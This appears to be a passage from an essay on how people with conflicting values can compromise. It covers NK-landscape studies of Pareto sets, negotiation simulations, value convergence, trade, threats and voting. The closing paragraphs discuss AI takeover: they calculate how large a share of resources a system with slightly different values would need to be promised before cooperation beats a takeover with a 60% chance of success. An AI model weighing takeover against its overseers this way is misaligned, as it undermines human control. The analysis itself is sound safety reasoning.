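Whether dividing is better than blending also depends on how quickly value falls as an outcome moves away from a person's ideal. Suppose again that there are 20 features, with A wanting all zeros and B wanting all ones. They can blend by setting ten features to zero and ten to one, or divide the resources equally and each build their own ideal. The table shows the value to each person, where d is the number of features that differ from that person's ideal.

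| Value of a future | Blending | Dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 − d²/4 | 75 | 50 |
| 100 − 5d | 50 | 50 |
| 100 / 2^d | 0.1 | 50 |

Blending is better if people don't much mind small departures from their ideal. If value is fragile, a blend can be nearly worthless to everyone, so dividing is much better.

### Compromises on random landscapes

Eight futures are too few to show what is typical, so researchers study MNK landscapes, which give each of M stakeholders an NK landscape over the same futures. In one version, they can set the correlation between the stakeholders' values. With five stakeholders, this correlation can't be below −0.25 for every pair, because five people can't all want the opposite of what the others want.

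Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, examined every future on landscapes with 18 features, 262,144 in all. With two stakeholders, the Pareto set shrank from about 26 futures (one in 10,000) when their values were strongly opposed to about three (one in 100,000) when they nearly agreed. With five stakeholders and a correlation of −0.2 between their values, the set contained about a tenth of all futures. Ruling out every future outside the Pareto set therefore leaves very few options for two stakeholders, but it may still leave many for a large group with opposing values.

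K had little effect on the number of Pareto options but a large effect on how far apart they were. With two stakeholders and a correlation of −0.4, the largest group of Pareto options connected by changing one feature at a time contained 42% of them when K was 2 and less than 10% when K was 10. The next table shows the average number of features a society must be able to change at once to move among all the Pareto options when the correlation is −0.2.

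| Stakeholders | K = 2 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

When two people's values involve many interactions, their compromises are almost as scattered as futures chosen at random, which differ in nine features on average. With five people, the compromises are closer together, partly because there are many more of them. Their number doesn't fully explain this, because Verel and colleagues found that with five stakeholders and K = 4, the largest connected group of compromises was 170 times larger than it would be among the same number of random futures.

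When stakeholders' values are similar, there are few Pareto options and they tend to be far apart, so finding one gives little help in finding the others. However, weighted sums work well when the correlation between values is 0.9, because nearly all the Pareto options are supported, meaning that they maximize some weighted sum. When values conflict, weighted sums miss many more of the Pareto options.

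Most Pareto options are also connected to some individual's peak. Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026), in *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization*, studied similar landscapes with K from 1 to 4. With four stakeholders, 95.6% of Pareto options belonged to a group, connected by single changes, that contained at least one stakeholder's peak. Most of these groups contained peaks of different stakeholders. Higher values of K split the Pareto set into more pieces. In the eight-future example, the whole Pareto set is one chain, 000–100–110–111, that contains every peak of both A and B.

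This suggests a practical way to look for compromises: find futures that are excellent for one person, then explore around them. But it helps a planner more than it helps people who each have a veto. Every step from one Pareto option to another makes somebody worse off, and anyone who loses from a step may veto it, even if the chain is unbroken.

### Why mutual improvement stalls

If a society made only changes that benefit everyone, it would get stuck at 101 in the example. Changing any one reform from there would harm A or B, although both would prefer 000 or 110, which are each two changes away, to 101.

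In *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives*, Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) counted the futures that no single change can improve for one stakeholder without making another worse off. With two stakeholders, 18 features and K = 4, there were 672 on average when the correlation between the stakeholders' values was 0.9, and 82,093, almost a third of all futures, when it was −0.9. They also simulated walks that move to a random neighbour only if nobody loses and somebody gains. Their fitted formula implies that such a walk lasts about five steps at a correlation of 0.9 and about one step at −0.9.

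These walks get shorter as stakeholders disagree more and as their number grows. With 64 features and K = 4, walks took about ten steps for two stakeholders with a correlation of −0.4, for three with a correlation of 0.3 and for five with a correlation of 0.7. Mutual improvements can therefore be about as hard to find for five people who mostly agree as for two who mostly disagree.

Getting stuck in this way doesn't require any interaction between features. Suppose that there are 20 features, that each person's value simply adds up over them, and that each person is equally likely to prefer either setting of each feature. A given change benefits everyone with probability 1/2^M. The share of futures that no single change improves for everyone is then, on average:

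(1 − 1/2^M)^20

If any one person can block a change, 0.3% of societies with two people are stuck from the start, compared with 53% of those with five and 98% of those with ten.

Many of these stuck societies could improve by combining changes. If one change gives A 20 points and takes 5 from B, and another gives B 20 and takes 5 from A, both gain 15 from making the two together. The parties can find such a package by each saying how much they value each change, unless the changes interact. In that case, the value of each change depends on what else is in the package, so the parties have to search.

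### Negotiating when the clauses interact

In *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), Klein, Faratin and colleagues simulated such a search. Two negotiators had to agree on a contract with 100 optional clauses, which allows about 10^30 contracts. Each negotiator had a random value between −1 and 1 for every pair of clauses and scored a contract by adding up the values of the pairs it included. A mediator started with a random contract and repeatedly proposed adding or removing one clause. If both negotiators accepted, the new contract became the starting point for the next proposal.

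When both negotiators accepted only improvements, they reached 86% of the highest possible total value. In one typical run, they agreed to only two changes before getting stuck. When the clauses don't interact, the same approach reaches about 98%.

Klein and colleagues then tried negotiators that sometimes accepted a worse contract, as in the Metropolis algorithm, but became less tolerant of losses over time. Two such negotiators reached 98% of the highest total. But if only one of them made concessions, the contract moved towards the other's favourite.

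The first row of the table shows the results as shares of the best contract each negotiator could have had. In the first row, "holding out" means accepting only improvements, and in the other two it means exaggerating the strength of one's preferences.

| Procedure | Both cooperate | One holds out | Both hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators accept or reject | 0.84 each | 0.99 for the holdout, 0.51 for the other | 0.73 and 0.74 |
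| Mediator explores rejected contracts | 0.84 each | 0.93 for the holdout, 0.66 for the other | 0.81 each |
| The same mediator, with limits on one-sided wins | 0.84 each | 0.78 for the holdout, 0.81 for the other | 0.79 each |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each negotiator gains by holding out, whatever the other side does, but both do worse if both hold out than if both cooperate. Responding in kind to the other side's behaviour helps only partly, because it takes several hundred proposals to tell a stubborn negotiator from a flexible one, and by then the parties have settled much of the contract.

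In the second row, the mediator takes the risks by sometimes continuing from a contract that one or both negotiators have rejected. Each negotiator labels every acceptance or rejection as strong or weak. With honest voting, this method reached about 99% of the highest total, but a negotiator could gain by calling every preference strong.

The solution in the third row was to keep a running count of how often each side got its way over the other's objection, and never let the difference exceed three. Honesty then becomes the better policy whatever the other side does, because an exaggerator wastes many of its wins on changes it barely cares about, while an honest negotiator wins mostly on changes that matter to it.

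This is encouraging, because negotiators can cross a valley by considering many bad contracts without anyone having to live under them. A society that reforms itself one step at a time can't avoid the bad stages this way. But the method requires people to judge arrangements they have never experienced, which Gaus thought they do badly.

The experiment was also easier than most politics because it had only two parties, and the clauses affected their values only individually or in pairs. Klein and colleagues expected interactions among larger sets of clauses to be harder to handle. They tested several patterns of exaggeration, but not threats or a biased mediator. Reaching the better contracts also took about 800 proposals rather than 100, and each vote reveals information an opponent could use.

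### Whether values will converge

Compromise would matter less if people eventually came to want the same things. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would adopt accurate moral views and act on them.

People widely agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, but these goods are useful for almost any goal, so this agreement doesn't show that people have the same final goals. Someone who wants the most pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible will both cure diseases first. Once they have the technology to pursue their goals precisely, they may build entirely different societies. Some present agreement also results from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a revelation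 at a time of intense pressure from the US government.

People have done little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare us to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but that gives little reason to expect them to be close after walking 100 miles in slightly different directions.

This comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. If good arguments do, more reflection could make people's values converge, like Levinthal's organisations on a landscape with one peak. The spread of liberal values over the past few centuries might be evidence of such a pull. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest other explanations, such as historical accident or the economic advantages of liberal societies. We also judge this change by modern values, so it is unsurprising that it looks like progress to us.

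AI advisers could correct many factual and logical mistakes, which may cause a large share of current moral disagreement. But people who start with different intuitions and different views about how to reflect could still reach different conclusions. Some people may not want to follow the advice at all. Politicians, for example, usually ask advisers how to act on a set of beliefs, and seldom whether those beliefs are wrong.

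Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, people are unlikely to agree closely enough, because even two people who both want to maximise pleasure must settle which experiences and which kinds of mind are best. The second half of the dilemma depends on good futures being rare, since approximate agreement is enough if a wider range of futures is good.

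Greater wealth might make people more generous, since they run out of things to want for themselves. The evidence for this is weak so far. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. And some selfish wishes, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, have no natural limit.

### Trade between moral views

If people don't converge, they may still be able to trade. Forethought imagines a majority that wants an ordinary utopia and a minority that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best it can imagine, even if the minority began with little power.

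This works because the groups want different things. They may also differ in which places they value, how much they mind waiting, and how they feel about risk. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy more than one group. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings with both, which Forethought calls a "hybrid good". A hybrid good is a blend that stays high on both groups' landscapes.

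Two groups gain much less from trade if the value each gets rises in proportion to its resources and each has a very specific idea of how to use them. Neither can give up resources without losing a proportionate amount of value, and a use that blends both ideas is worth little to either. Groups with similar values can even be the worst trading partners. For example, two people who care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

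A group with such values can therefore expect to keep roughly the share of resources it starts with. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people whose values rise in proportion to resources. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, their share would be about 1%, and they would still have to agree among themselves.

The prospects for convergence and trade have made MacAskill more optimistic. He once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%.

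Some agreements may also be easier to reach early. Many people today would settle for a modest amount of wealth and security, which would take few resources to provide. Once they are very rich, their remaining wishes may be ones that no amount of wealth would fully satisfy. But making agreements early conflicts with the reasons for keeping choices open until we understand them better.

### Threats and bans

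Stakeholders who can make deals can also make threats. Suppose A and B are at 000, and A can set up a joint force without B's consent. A threatens to do so unless B agrees to 111. Carrying out the threat would lead to 001, which is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. B would get 35 at 111, so B may give in and end up with 35 instead of 60. If B refuses and A goes ahead, both are worse off than before.

Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the concern that groups might alter their own motives or bind themselves in advance to make their threats credible. Technology that makes contracts reliable could also make threats credible. A few carried-out threats could cancel a great deal of good if harm takes few resources to produce. For example, if a unit of resources can do 50 times as much harm as good, spending 2% of all resources on harm would outweigh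 the good done by the other 98%.

If even a small but significant number of threats are carried out, Forethought expects trade to lead to a near-best future only on a narrow set of moral views, those on which there is a limit to how good a future can be, goods can offset bads, and bads don't weigh much more heavily than goods. If a society can prevent such threats, trade falls short of a near-best future mainly on views where value keeps rising in proportion to resources. Preventing threats may therefore be worth large sacrifices, although Forethought is unsure whether all the groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

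Under voting, a majority can ban something it cares little about, even if a minority values it more than anything else. The minority could offer to pay for permission, but only if the rules allow such a deal.

Interaction between features also causes a problem when people vote on one feature at a time. Suppose three people each want exactly two of the three reforms, and their favourite futures are 110, 101 and 011. Each reform has the support of two people out of three, so separate majority votes adopt all three reforms and lead to 111, even if everyone thinks that is the worst possible future. An AI developer who polled the public on one rule at a time could likewise end up with a set of rules that nobody would choose as a whole.

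Voting on whole packages avoids this result, but with 20 features voters would have more than a million packages to choose from. If people can identify which features interact, they can vote on each interacting group as a package and on the other features separately.

### Whether many agents make value less fragile

When one agent with slightly wrong values controls the future, the result may be nearly worthless to everyone else. Carlsmith asks whether this danger is smaller if many agents share control, even when none of them has exactly our values. He reports that people often think so, but he doesn't find the arguments very strong.

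The claim is about a world where nobody with exactly our values has any power, so assuming that one of many agents will have our values changes the question. Carlsmith also gives two reasons why many agents might be no better than one. They could merge their goals and act as a single agent, or they could divide the universe and each optimise their own part as intensely as a single ruler would.

The random landscapes used for proxies suggest that merging and dividing have different effects. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone's values are normally distributed and any two people's values have a correlation of 0.5. On such landscapes, optimising a value function achieves a share of our best possible gain equal to that function's correlation with our values. A future that is ideal for one other person keeps 50% of our gain. If ten other people instead optimise the average of their values,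 the share rises to 67%, and it approaches 71% as the number of people grows, because averaging cancels some of what is peculiar to each person and leaves what they have in common.

If the same people divide the universe, each part keeps 50% of our gain on average, however many of them there are. Merging is therefore better for someone with no power, at least on this scale. But merging helps only if the agents' differences are independent, so ten AI systems that learned the same mistake in training are no better than one.

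The conclusion reverses if we control our own share of the resources and value is a product of many factors. Suppose the best future is 100 doublings above the average one. Keeping 71% of the gain then means losing 29 doublings, which leaves about two billionths of the best value. Controlling 1% of the resources ourselves would give us 1% of the best value. For someone with fragile values, a small guaranteed share is worth far more than a small influence over a common plan.

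Such shares could last longer if agents wanted each other to have them. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that agents might value autonomy for its own sake, so that each would prefer the others to run their own parts of the future. Values like these would not be fragile in the usual way. But it is unclear whether agents would still respect autonomy after long reflection.

Carlsmith thinks sharing power could also reduce the danger from AI systems with slightly different values. If people could credibly promise such a system a future it finds acceptable, it would have less to gain from a takeover.

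How much they would have to promise depends on how easily the system is satisfied. Suppose a takeover has a 60% chance of giving the system everything it wants and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If the system's satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, cooperation is the better choice only if it is promised more than 60% of all resources. If its satisfaction with a share r is instead r/(r + 0.001), as in the earlier example of an agent that is easy to please, a share of 0.2% would give it about 67% satisfaction, which is already better than attempting a takeover.
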